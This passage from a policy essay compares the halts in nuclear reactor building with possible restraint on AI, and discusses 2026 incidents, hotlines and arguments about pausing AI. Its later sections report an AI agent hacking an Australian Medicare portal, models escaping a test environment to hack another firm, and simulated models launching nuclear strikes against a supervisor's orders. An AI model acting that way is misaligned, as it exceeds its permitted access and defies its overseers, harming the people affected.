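When a country closes a working reactor, researchers can see what replaces it, and Germany is the best-known example. After Fukushima it closed about half its nuclear plants within months, and it shut the last three reactors in April 2023. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, whose study Makarin and colleagues summarise, found that Germany burned more fossil fuel to replace the lost nuclear power. They estimated the social cost of the first closures, largely from air pollution, at 3 to 8 billion euros a year.

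A rough calculation suggests that this was far more than the closures saved by avoiding accidents. Two accidents have received the top severity rating in about 20,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year), or one per 10,000 reactor-years. Japan's government estimated in 2016 that dealing with Fukushima would cost 21.5 trillion yen, or about $166 billion. At that rate and cost, the expected cost of accidents at the eight reactors Germany closed in 2011 would be about $130 million a year. Even at the low end of the closures' estimated cost, the accident rate would have to be more than twenty times higher for them to save as much as they cost. Two accidents are too few to establish a reliable rate, but an error that large seems unlikely for well-run German plants.

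Within about a year of Fukushima, Japan suspended all 54 of its reactors, which had produced around 30% of the country's electricity. Only 12 were running again by February 2024. Poberejsky and Gex cite estimates of about 4,500 deaths from cold between 2011 and 2014, due to higher electricity prices, and about 23,000 from air pollution between 2011 and 2017. By contrast, a United Nations scientific committee has documented no harm to Fukushima residents' health that it could directly attribute to radiation.

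Stopping the other reactors to inspect them was reasonable in the spring of 2011, when nobody knew how many had the same weakness. Keeping most of them shut for over a decade is much harder to justify.

These cases show that closing a working reactor early can be very costly. They are weaker evidence that building new ones would have been worthwhile, because a country that keeps an old reactor has already paid to build it.

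### The case for the halt

Fewer reactors mean fewer accidents. Makarin and colleagues do not quantify this benefit because meltdowns are so rare. If the 389 missing reactors had opened steadily over 38 years, they would have added about 7,400 reactor-years. At the historical rate, there would have been roughly an even chance of at least one more accident with the top severity rating.

Such an accident would have been very serious. The emergency response and clean-up at Chernobyl took more than 500,000 workers and cost about $68 billion, and Belarus spent 22% of its 1991 national budget on the aftermath. In Britain, some restrictions on sheep farms lasted until 2012. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* reports that caesium contaminated 3,110 square kilometres badly enough to require evacuation. Even so, if the missing reactors would mostly have replaced coal, one more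 Chernobyl would probably have killed fewer people than the extra pollution did.

A better argument for the restraint is that the remaining reactors became safer and more productive. American reactors produced only about 60% of their maximum output until 1985, but about 90% by 2000. For a fleet of around 100, the gain was equivalent to adding 50 reactors running at the old rate. The reforms after Three Mile Island, including INPO's inspections, probably contributed. Competition did too, as deregulation in the late 1990s made plants more efficient with no detectable loss of safety, according to studies that Makarin and colleagues cite. Poberejsky and Gex appear to assume this high productivity for their hypothetical reactors, even though their scenario removes the accident that prompted many of the reforms.

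Nuclear waste and nuclear weapons were reasons for restraint before either accident. The United States still has no permanent site for spent fuel, and 200 more reactors would have roughly tripled the amount it produces each year. Recycling spent fuel usually involves separating out plutonium, which a country can use in bombs. President Carter put off commercial recycling indefinitely in 1977, two years before Three Mile Island. The risk of spreading weapons is a stronger objection to exporting reactors and fuel technology than to building more reactors in the United States or France, which both already had the bomb.

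The economic case for reactors depends heavily on how investors value income in the distant future. Poberejsky and Gex calculate a new reactor's break-even price under two sets of assumptions, which include a discount rate, the percentage by which an investor marks down income for each year of waiting. With a 40-year life, a construction cost of $14 billion per gigawatt and a discount rate of 7%, the price is $228 per megawatt-hour. With an 80-year life, $10 billion per gigawatt and a discount rate that starts at 4% and falls over time, it is $81. A government might reasonably use the second set of assumptions, but a private company that has to borrow at market rates could not. Many of the reactors that were never built would therefore have needed public money, which could have paid for cleaner coal plants or better insulation instead.

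Germany's reactor closures and the length of Japan's shutdown look like clear cases of going too far. The American halt probably caused deaths too, but much of the halt would have happened without the accidents, and the published death totals are too high.

### Old reactors that nobody replaced

The halt in new building also affected the safety of existing reactors. Makarin and colleagues found that, after Chernobyl, the average reactor in a democracy became almost four years older and about two-thirds of a design generation less advanced, relative to reactors in other countries. Countries that still needed the power kept old plants open past their planned retirement dates.

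They estimated the danger from a database of nuclear incidents from 1950 to 2014, calculating how often incidents occurred at reactors of each age and design. Incidents were more frequent at older reactors and in earlier designs. Relative to other countries, the predicted risk in democracies rose by about a quarter of the overall average. By the engineering estimates they cite, designs from the 1990s onwards should suffer core damage between 3 and 60 times in 100 million reactor-years, compared with 1,000 times for the previous generation. The figure for the older designs, equivalent to one core meltdown per 100,000 reactor-years, looks very optimistic, since the actual rate worldwide has been far higher. But the newer designs have a real advantage, because many can cool themselves by gravity and natural circulation if the pumps fail.

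This is evidence that the halt had an unwelcome side effect, but it doesn't show that the halt made nuclear power more dangerous overall. Most incidents in the database were much smaller than meltdowns, and the prediction doesn't account for improvements that operators made to old plants. New reactors would have reduced the total risk only if utilities had closed old reactors as the new ones opened, because otherwise there would have been more reactors that could fail.

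### The revival of 2025 and 2026

The halt is now weakening. The United States is trying to restart three closed nuclear plants, including the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, with up to $4.4 billion in federal loans, according to the Associated Press' *US is reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing electricity demand* (2026). No commercial reactor is known to have produced power again after its owner began to decommission it.

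All three plants closed before their licences ran out, largely because their electricity seemed too expensive. Unit 1 at Three Mile Island ran until 2019, forty years after the accident at Unit 2. Replacing the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa with wind and other cheaper sources was expected to save customers $300 million. The plants are attractive again because technology companies want large amounts of carbon-free power for data centres, and two of the three have contracts with companies that will pay extra for it. This fits the view that slow demand and cost did much to stop reactor building in the 1970s.

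Constellation, which owns Unit 1, has renamed the plant the Crane Clean Energy Center. Regulators found in September that the restart would have no significant environmental impact (World Nuclear News, *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart*, 2026). Constellation aims to have the plant producing electricity before the end of 2027 (Acharya, *Three Mile Island restart closes in on NRC approval*, 2026). The Palisades plant in Michigan is further ahead. Workers there began loading fuel in August but paused after a fuel assembly tilted.

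Companies are also getting more power out of reactors that never closed. Under a 20-year contract with Google, Constellation will upgrade 11 of them to add 890 megawatts, about as much as one new reactor (Patel 2026, *Google Deal Backs 890 MW of Constellation Nuclear Uprates*). Canary Media's *Constellation and Google go in on nuclear uprates* values the deal at $4.3 billion, but argues that a true revival also requires restarts and new construction.

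New construction has moved more slowly. In October 2025 the US government and the owners of Westinghouse, a reactor manufacturer, announced a plan for at least $80 billion worth of new reactors, but the plan was not an order. Belgium's parliament voted in May 2025 to repeal a 2003 law requiring a nuclear phase-out. The same year, Italy's government approved a bill to allow reactors again, almost forty years after the referendum that led the country to close them. Such measures remove a legal obstacle, but new reactors still need funding.

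### The ratchet in reverse

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order to reform the NRC. The order directed the agency to refocus on encouraging new nuclear power, as Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* describes it. Several large changes followed in the second half of 2026:

- In July the NRC proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing, which Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, calls possibly its most consequential in a generation.
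- In October it finished a rule that lets companies support their applications with test results from reactors that the Energy Department or the Department of War has authorised (Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026)).
- Later that month it set new timetables for hearings in which opponents challenge a licence. Most should end in about a year and the simplest in six months, Newsroom America reports.
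- In November it narrowed the work of its independent committee of safety experts to new designs and the most important safety questions (Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026)).

Nuclear regulation can therefore be loosened, although this took several decades, a surge in demand for electricity and a president who wanted more reactors. Some of the changes seem sensible. Repeating a test that another department has already done properly is wasteful, and companies must still explain how their reactor differs from the one tested. The chairman of the expert committee supports the new limits on the committee's work.

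Critics worry that the rush to power data centres is weakening safety. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists told the Associated Press that public money should go towards reducing safety risks. Most American plants date from 1970 to 1990 and were designed for the natural disasters of that time, but climate change is making extreme weather worse. Lyman thinks the closed plants could run again if their owners spent enough to reach the right level of safety, but said, "That's not happening at this point." Some people near Three Mile Island are also uneasy about the restart, according to The Express' *Concern persists as former Three Mile Island nuclear plant progresses* (2026).

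Most of the new rules are too recent to have had much effect, and none of this shows that they have made any reactor dangerous. The reason for the changes is still concerning. Congress created the NRC in 1974 to separate the regulation of reactors from their promotion, and an order to encourage nuclear power blurs that separation. Regulators are also changing many rules at once under political deadlines, which makes it harder to tell the useless rules from those that prevent accidents.

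### What the revival cannot quickly recover

The three restarts will add 2.25 gigawatts and the Google upgrades 0.89. Together that is about 2% of the 139 gigawatts that Poberejsky and Gex think the country lacked in 2020, even without their giant reactors. Restarts are also limited because the United States has few closed plants in good enough condition.

Each restart needs trained workers, fuel, working equipment and a restored licence. Connecting to the grid can also be a problem. Constellation needed federal approval to transfer 760 megawatts of connection rights to Crane from a plant in Philadelphia (World Nuclear News' *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project* (2026)).

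New reactors need much more: factories that can make the largest parts, crews who have built a reactor before, and lenders who believe the schedule. The industry can regain these only by building several reactors in a row, and the first few are likely to be slow and expensive. Faster licensing would help, but the industry would still need that experience.

Reactors worldwide have taken an average of about seven and a half years from the start of construction to commercial operation. An American company that ordered one at the end of 2026 would need a licence before it could start building, so even at that pace it would be unlikely to get power before the mid-2030s. By then, most of the reactors now running in the United States will be more than 50 years old.

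## Whether an AI disaster would lead to restraint

Restraint in the nuclear cases seems to have depended on leaders' fear and sense of control, and on whether the crisis had a clear cause and rivals had a shared danger, a ready remedy and a way to negotiate it. These factors seem to have mattered more than how much damage a crisis did. AI in late 2026 meets these conditions only in part, and mostly in ways that favour agreements requiring little sacrifice from governments. Several incidents that year give a first indication of how governments respond.

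### The incidents of 2026

In June 2026 an AI agent belonging to OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, broke into an online statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, often by operating other software. This one opened both public and non-public files, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026).

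The Australian public did not hear about the Medicare breach until late September. Kobie (2026) reports in *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* that officials were furious at the delay. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the breach in a speech to the United Nations and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed. Hollingworth (2026) reports in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* that three other government systems may also have been compromised. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts showing that there were also delays, and worries, inside the Australian government. The same magazine reported in November that Australia was planning a crackdown on AI, although Albanese had called the direct effects minor.

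The Medicare breach may have been too small to change much outside Australia, although Three Mile Island injured almost nobody and still attracted far more attention than earlier American reactor accidents, some of them fatal. Timing probably mattered too, because Americans followed the 1979 accident as it unfolded, whereas Australians learned of the breach about three months after it happened, when there was no immediate danger to escape.

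In November a series of outages hit American banks, technology companies and government systems. Officials told a House committee that they saw no sign of a coordinated cyberattack, according to CBS News' *"No indication" recent outages are related to coordinated cyberattacks, officials say* (2026). Senator Mark Warner agreed, but suggested that repairs to software flaws found with AI might be straining networks (IANS's *US Senator says recent outages show no sign of cyberattack so far* (2026)). Most of the experts in International Business Times' *Cyber Experts Mostly Blame Interconnected Systems and AI 'Patching' For Outages* (2026) blamed these hurried repairs and the way computer systems depend on one another.

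The outages affected far more people than the Medicare breach, but nobody could say with confidence what part AI had played. Even if Warner is right, the case for restraint is weak. AI would have contributed by finding real flaws faster than engineers could safely fix them, and attackers with similar tools could have found the same flaws.

In the same week, the FBI warned that hackers had used autonomous AI tools against companies in the United States and abroad, and that human defenders might not be able to keep up (Raw Story's *'Seems like something'* (2026), relaying a TechCrunch report). AI's part in these attacks is fairly clear, but hacking is a familiar crime, and governments routinely respond by warning companies, urging them to fix their software and looking for the culprits. Hackers' use of AI mostly gives officials a reason to do more of the same.

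### Fear and control at the top

Cohen's theory requires a leader to believe that catastrophe may be hours or days away. Neither the American nor the Chinese president has shown any sign of believing this about AI. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'*, a news report from September 2026, notes that Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi says the technology must develop under human control. After they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said they had discussed superintelligence and shared a strong interest in it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). Superintelligence usually means AI far more capable than people, though the Trump administration now uses the word for AI in general.

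An AI disaster could lead to restraint, but it might instead make countries afraid of falling behind their rivals. Sputnik had that effect on Americans, and they built more missiles. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, reasoned similarly about "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers use in cyberattacks. He said the best defence was for American laboratories to keep their technological lead (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). If an AI disaster seems to come from a rival's technology, leaders may well conclude that they need to move faster.

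Leaders could also have too much or too little confidence in their ability to control AI. A company that runs a model on its own computers can restrict it or switch it off, so a president may reasonably think the danger is manageable. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes experiments that give some reason for doubt. In one study, researchers had five language models play national decision-makers in simulated conflicts. All five tended to escalate, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear options. In a later study of 12 newer models, researchers observed models launching simulated nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. Developers have since replaced these models, and a simulation does not show what a military system would do in the field. But the results suggest that leaders cannot assume a model will obey.

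A leader who thinks rivals will build dangerous AI whatever he does has too little sense of control and, like Castro in 1962, may see no benefit in caution. An AI disaster would probably encourage restraint most if it showed both that the danger was real and that governments could do something about it. If it showed only the danger, governments might become fatalistic.

### Finding out what happened

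An AI accident leaves no signal comparable to Chernobyl's fallout or the tremor from an underground nuclear test. Much of the evidence is likely to be in records that the developer or the victim controls, so foreign governments may learn nothing until one of those parties discloses what happened.

Even with full records, people may disagree about the cause. The fault could lie in the model, its instructions, the company that connected it to other systems, or an attacker who tampered with it. The Medicare breach shows that the cause is sometimes clear. An agent's records could give investigators more detail than a wrecked reactor would, if the company kept the records and handed them over.

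Checking compliance with an agreement is harder still. Fujimoto and Benz give the example of the treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, which covered the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, although the two looked identical from the outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Nobody has a comparable test for AI. Researchers are trying to understand how models work internally, but their methods do not yet give conclusive evidence that experts everywhere would accept.

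Some researchers therefore want to control computer chips, much as governments control uranium and plutonium. Hatz describes several such proposals, which rely on advanced chips being physical objects with few suppliers. This is a serious answer to the claim that AI leaves nothing to inspect, but a chip's location does not show what it is computing or for whom. When the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China in November, it also had to cover data centres in other countries where Chinese customers can rent computing power.

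Models are also easy to copy. A trained model is a large file of numbers, and anyone who obtains the file can run it on suitable computers. Two governments that agree to destroy a missile can watch it being cut up, but neither can prove that it has deleted every copy of a model. Secrecy might not prevent copying. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose work Hatz reviews, notes that Soviet spies got into the wartime American bomb project despite its strict security. He expects the key ideas behind powerful AI to leak at a similar rate, leaving the leading project little time to work on safety before its rivals catch up.

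### Whether the harm would be shared

The Medicare breach crossed a border, but it harmed a country that cannot restrain AI development on its own. Australia can regulate what companies do on its territory and complain at the United Nations, but the most advanced developers are mainly in the United States and China, and the breach harmed neither government. At Chernobyl, by contrast, the Soviet Union produced the fallout and also suffered most from it.

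The Non-Proliferation Treaty succeeded where the Baruch Plan had failed. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the treaty became possible only after both superpowers were vulnerable and saw that stopping the spread of nuclear weapons served them both. They think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an understanding of what would make AI stable.

AI may cause more shared harm than reactors. A reactor accident starts in one place, but companies in many countries may use the same AI model, so one fault could affect all of them at about the same time. Washington and Beijing also have reason to fear criminals or terrorists with capable AI, much as China's first nuclear test in 1964 reminded Washington and Moscow of a danger they shared.

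An AI accident that hurt both the United States and China would probably do more for cooperation than a deliberate attack with AI that did the same damage, because an attack gives people somebody to be angry with. If hackers used a Chinese model to shut down American hospitals, many Americans would blame China, whether or not its government was involved.

### Remedies and somebody to negotiate them

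Many remedies have already been proposed. Hatz's review includes proposals for an international agency like the IAEA. It also includes "Chips for Peace", a plan in which participating countries would regulate the most advanced AI, share its benefits widely and jointly withhold essential inputs from countries that don't join.

The larger schemes could fail for the same reason as the Baruch Plan, since Beijing could easily see chip controls as an attempt to preserve American superiority. Zaidi and Dafoe, whom Hatz cites, are somewhat more hopeful about the effect of a shock. They found that between 1944 and 1951 governments seriously considered proposals that would normally have seemed naive. An AI disaster might have the same effect, although none of the proposals for international control in those years succeeded.

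Fujimoto and Benz, who want AI researchers to take a leading part in arms control, concede that it may be too early to limit military AI, because governments are still working out what they want from it. They recommend confidence-building measures, which reduce danger through openness and cooperation instead of agreed limits. They also cite a warning from Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison that AI could change substantially while diplomats are still negotiating. The test ban took almost five years from the start of formal talks, longer than the time between ChatGPT's release in late 2022 and the end of 2026.

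No organisation for AI has the technical staff, standing and membership that the IAEA had in 1986. The United States and China have so far used an existing channel, holding an AI dialogue in September as part of their regular trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). A wider body looks unlikely for now. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)).

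The lack of an "IAEA for AI" may matter less than it seems. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain finished negotiating the test ban in Moscow in ten days without an international agency to run the talks. If two governments can settle most of the problem between themselves, they mainly need officials who can talk to each other. A body like the IAEA would matter more if an agreement had to include dozens of countries or send inspectors into data centres.

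### What stopping would cost

A simple calculation shows why a warning shot could strengthen the case for an agreement without making anybody stop. Suppose that two rival governments each have an AI project. Each project adds a probability *r* of a disaster that would cost both governments *L*, and brings its owner a gain *g*. A government that stops alone also loses *a*, because its rival pulls ahead. Then

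stopping alone pays if *r* × *L* > *g* + *a*

stopping together pays if 2*r* × *L* > *g*

Suppose *L* is 100, *g* is 8 and *a* is 6, and leaders at first put *r* at 5%. A government that stops alone avoids an expected loss of 5 but gives up 14. If both stop, each avoids 10 and gives up 8. If both governments raise their estimate of *r* to 9% after an accident, the net benefit of stopping together rises from 2 to 10, but a government that stops alone still gives up 14 to avoid an expected loss of 9. Each now has much more to gain from an agreement but still has no reason to stop first. If each could cheat without being caught, the agreement might not last.

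For a country deciding whether to build reactors, *a* is close to zero, which is why utilities and voters could stop without a treaty. The size of *g* also matters, because if each government expected to gain 20 from continuing, even stopping together would not be worthwhile at 9%. The real figures are unknown, and much of the argument over AI is about how large *r* is. But many people expect AI to bring large economic and military gains, so probably only a very frightening accident would justify a complete halt. Limits on particular uses or especially dangerous systems would give up less of those gains, so a less frightening accident could justify them.

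Hatz describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which investment in safety can increase the danger by encouraging developers to release less mature systems. Suppose that safety work halves the risk from any system. A developer who would otherwise have waited until the risk fell to 10% might now release an earlier version, whose risk would have been 30% without the safety work. The actual risk is then 15%, higher than if the developer had waited. Stafford and colleagues also found that closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous.

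Much of the competition in AI is between private companies, whereas governments led the development of nuclear weapons. A government can bind all the companies on its territory with one law, so no domestic rival gains by ignoring it, but it cannot bind foreign companies. Governments are also customers of the AI industry. Defence contractors have formed partnerships with leading AI companies to build military applications, so the officials who would restrain the industry work alongside others who depend on its products.

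Companies can also restrain themselves, as reactor operators did when they founded INPO because each expected one bad accident to ruin the whole industry. AI companies might come to think this way if a disaster at one of them threatened to bring strict regulation on all. But a utility that spent more on safety generally did not lose customers to other utilities, whereas an AI company that delays a release may lose customers within weeks.

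### The proposal for an AI hotline

The easiest remedy is a way for governments to warn each other. In *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, Ruhl (2024) proposed a hotline for accidents involving either civilian or military AI. The two countries could set up a new line or agree to use an existing one. "We can't afford to wait for the AI equivalent of the Cuban missile crisis," he wrote. The table compares the proposal and a related idea with the Cold War arrangements they are modeled on.

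| Cold War agreement | What it provided | Proposed counterpart for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline Agreement, 1963 | A direct link between the American and Soviet leaders | A US–China line for AI incidents |
| Accidents Measures Agreement, 1971 | Use of the hotline for accidents with nuclear weapons; advance warning of some missile launches | Warnings of AI accidents; notice of very large training runs and new military AI systems |
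| Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | Rules to prevent dangerous encounters between the two navies | An agreement on incidents with autonomous military systems |

The National Security Commission on AI, an American advisory body, suggested the counterpart to the 1972 naval agreement. Zhou Bo, a Chinese senior colonel, has also praised that agreement as a model for managing the rivalry. Ruhl manages a fund that paid for further work on the idea, so he is not a neutral judge of it.

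He gives two examples of when a line might help. In one, an American drone loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and Washington wants to tell Beijing that whatever the drone is doing is unintended. In the other, China learns that an advanced system in a third country is accumulating money on the stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure, and the two governments have only minutes to respond.

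The United States and China adopted part of the proposal on 25 and 26 September 2026. In nearly identical statements, they announced a channel for AI incidents and set another AI dialogue for November (quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026)). They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Bessent later said the channel would let either side promptly warn the other about serious incidents (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)).

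The September announcement came in the same week as news of the Medicare breach, but the breach is unlikely to have caused it. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the first AI dialogue had already taken place, and that US officials had announced plans for an incident line before Trump and Xi met. Prominent people in technology and politics had also been calling for stricter regulation for weeks, which may have helped. The two governments agreed on the channel without a crisis between them, which supports Ruhl's view that rivals can take the easiest steps before anything terrible happens.

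### Objections to the hotline

The United States and China have had a hotline between their capitals since 1998 and a military telephone link since 2008, but Ruhl acknowledges that Beijing has ignored such tools in some crises, including the one over a Chinese spy balloon in 2023. He argues that this is a reason to build the habit of using them. His best example of their use is from 2020, when the top American general reportedly used the military link to reassure his Chinese counterpart, who feared a surprise attack. Outsiders cannot tell how typical that success was, because most such conversations are secret.

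The new channel is also vague. In mid-November, public statements still did not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). On the eve of the Shenzhen meeting, a risk analyst still thought an AI security hotline was possible (Stan, *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*, 2026), which suggests that the September announcement had not settled much. The notification convention that followed Chernobyl is similarly vague about when a country must report an accident.

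A harder problem is that a government on the hotline may not know about the accident. In 1962 Kennedy and Khrushchev each controlled the weapons they needed to discuss. But an AI company may be the first to discover that one of its systems has done something dangerous, and Australia's experience shows how long it can take a government to find out. A hotline between capitals would work much better if each country also required its companies to report serious incidents within hours or days.

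Governments may also hesitate to warn a rival if the warning reveals a weakness. Hatz describes Jeffrey Ding's research on American nuclear safety cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Ding found that sharing the more complex safety technologies required close cooperation and a lot of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. This risk is a strong objection to sharing the details of how a model failed, but a weaker objection to a brief warning that a system is malfunctioning and that its behaviour is not an attack.

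### Guardrails and chip controls in the same week

On Monday 16 November, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. Three days later, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, BigGo Finance reports. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) think the new curbs, an unfinished tariff deal and shifting politics in Washington will test how well the two countries can keep getting along.

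Bessent said that, as one of the guardrails, Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, and that the two countries' competition over AI would not affect this (AsiaOne). He may well be right that the agreement will survive the competition, because it restricts them so little. Generals in both countries presumably want to keep such decisions anyway, just as American weapons laboratories could accept a test ban that still let them test underground.

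The promise would still be useful if it discouraged either side from saving time by handing a dangerous decision to software. But it is much harder to check than the test ban was, because other countries could not tell whether an officer had considered an attack carefully or had only approved a computer's recommendation.

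## Whether restraint on AI could outlast its purpose

The guardrails that Trump and Xi agreed to in Shenzhen will burden their countries very little. Some people still worry that fear of AI will lead to restrictions so heavy or long-lasting that they do more harm than good. The halt in building nuclear reactors is the obvious precedent.

### The fear of an "AI Chernobyl"

*The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment*, a March 2025 article from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, presents overreaction as a threat to American power. At the time, the Trump administration was drafting a plan for American dominance in AI and reportedly intended to dismantle the government's AI Safety Institute. The article warns that one large disaster, such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon made with AI's help, could turn the public against the technology and lead to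 restrictive rules. These rules would delay new drugs and other benefits, and China might overtake the United States.

CNAS therefore wants the government to take limited steps before a disaster. It recommends that the government keep experts who can test the most advanced models, collect reports of AI incidents in one place and plan its emergency response with AI companies. Even people who dislike regulation have a reason to support these steps if the likely alternative is much harsher rules after an accident.

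The article's nuclear evidence is more one-sided than the record. It cites estimates that Three Mile Island was associated with a 72% fall in reactor construction worldwide, and that countries were over 90% less likely to build nuclear plants after Chernobyl than before. But reactor construction was already declining before either accident, and Csereklyei found no worldwide effect from Three Mile Island. The article's claim that public opinion turned against nuclear power is better supported. By 1984, nearly two-thirds of Americans opposed expanding it.

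The reactor builders of 1979 were also in a much weaker position than AI companies are now. Their customers had surplus capacity and their costs were climbing, whereas demand for AI is growing quickly. An AI accident would probably have to be much worse than Three Mile Island to cause a comparable halt. Even without causing a halt, an accident could give AI's opponents a better argument, as Chernobyl did for coal miners and fossil fuel companies. AI has many potential opponents of this kind among the workers and businesses it may replace.

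### Bostrom's warning about a permanent halt

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) did much to spread concern about AI, worries that a halt to AI development might never end. Earlier, in the Oxford Martin School's undated *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, he called the question of whether to stop building AI "somewhat idle", because too many people in too many fields had strong incentives to keep making small advances. In *Artificial intelligence* (2016), however, he was already telling the Financial Times that it would be a tragedy if nobody ever developed superintelligence.

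In 2023 Bostrom told the online magazine UnHerd that a "permafrost", in which nobody ever builds advanced AI, was still unlikely but less so than a year earlier. He feared that AI might acquire such a stigma that nobody could say anything good about it, and compared public alarm to a wrecking ball that nobody can control precisely. Someone then announced on social media that Bostrom regretted focusing on AI risk. *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, a reply by the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces the relevant part of the interview, which shows a smaller change of mind than the post suggested. Bostrom did express that regret, but he also said that concern should be slightly higher than it was.

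Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. One is that a short moratorium becomes a permanent ban, or that governments keep extending it without ever declaring it permanent. He suggests two ways this might happen. First, people dread immediate costs far more than distant ones, so officials might postpone the launch of superintelligence each time the date arrived. Second, delay could be endless even if everyone behaved consistently, because the people in charge may always be fairly young and healthy, with good reason to wait a few decades. When those decades have passed, other people will be in charge, with the same reason to wait.

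Bostrom thinks competition would probably keep restraint from outlasting its purpose. A company that uses its lead to do safety work has to resume development once a rival catches up. A government can hold its companies back for longer, and he thinks it is more likely to do so for too long under pressure from a popular movement against AI than on technical advice. A strictly enforced worldwide prohibition is the most likely to become permanent because no rival would be left to catch up, which is also what would make it effective. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who believe that superintelligence built soon would almost certainly kill everyone, have proposed a ban under a treaty of unlimited duration, though Bostrom notes that they seem to want superintelligence eventually.

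The reactor halt supports part of Bostrom's argument. After Three Mile Island, the American regulator formally suspended new licences only briefly, but the halt in orders lasted for decades, though nobody had declared one. The swimmer is a poor comparison, however. Utilities held off because they thought reactors were a bad investment and had coal and gas to burn instead, not because they lost their nerve each time an order was due.

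Competition did not end the American halt in reactor construction either. In July 2024 China had 25 reactors under construction and the United States had none, according to Reason's *We Need More Three Mile Islands*. But falling behind in reactors did not threaten American security, while many people in Washington think falling behind in AI would.

### Why too little restraint may be likelier

Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, agreed with Bostrom that overshoot was a real risk. He thought underreaction was far more likely and would do far more harm, although he had written in 2022 that MIRI's leaders would consider a permanent halt the worst catastrophe in history. He expected some overreaction in any realistic future in which humanity survives, because societies seldom get such things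 exactly right.

Mowshowitz put the chance that humanity never builds advanced AI above 1% but below 10%, provided that it isn't too hard to build and civilisation lasts a few more decades. He complained that some opponents of restraint switch, as it suits them, between claiming that nobody can stop AI and claiming that a little too much worry could stop it for ever. The two claims can't both be true, and he found the first more plausible because the incentives to build AI are so strong.

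Events in 2026 mostly support Bensinger and Mowshowitz. In July OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked into another company's systems. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, cited this incident in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) as one of his reasons to slow AI development. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that other major developers backed him, but policymakers' reactions were mixed. On 29 September Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The accord is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating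 ambition*.

Some of the industry's leaders were therefore asking for more restraint than the American government was willing to impose. But the OpenAI incident hurt nobody, so it is weak evidence of how the government would respond to the kind of disaster CNAS fears.

People who favour a pause can also argue that a mistaken pause is easier to correct than a catastrophe. Mowshowitz considers a permanent halt far less tragic than everyone dying, and he doubts that fear could keep a society from building AI indefinitely. The nuclear record partly supports him, since the United States and Italy are both now trying to undo their halts. But it took them about four decades, and ending a halt doesn't help the people who died from the extra air pollution. Bostrom makes a similar point about AI. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from disease and ageing, and he thinks superintelligence could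 save many of the people who would otherwise die later. If he is right, some of them would die because of a pause, even one that ended on time.

### An illustration: when a pause pays

Count safe advanced AI as 1, a catastrophe as 0 and never building it as *s*, which lies somewhere in between. Suppose that going ahead now carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, so its expected value is 0.90. A pause would give researchers time to cut the risk to 5%, but with probability *q* it would become permanent. The pause pays if

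(1 − *q*) × 0.95 + *q* × *s* > 0.90

or, rearranged, if *q* < 0.05 / (0.95 − *s*).

If never building AI would be as bad as a catastrophe (*s* = 0), the pause is worthwhile only if the chance of it becoming permanent is below about 5%. If never building it would be half as good as safe AI (*s* = 0.5), the limit is about 11%. The table gives the limit for these and some other invented numbers.

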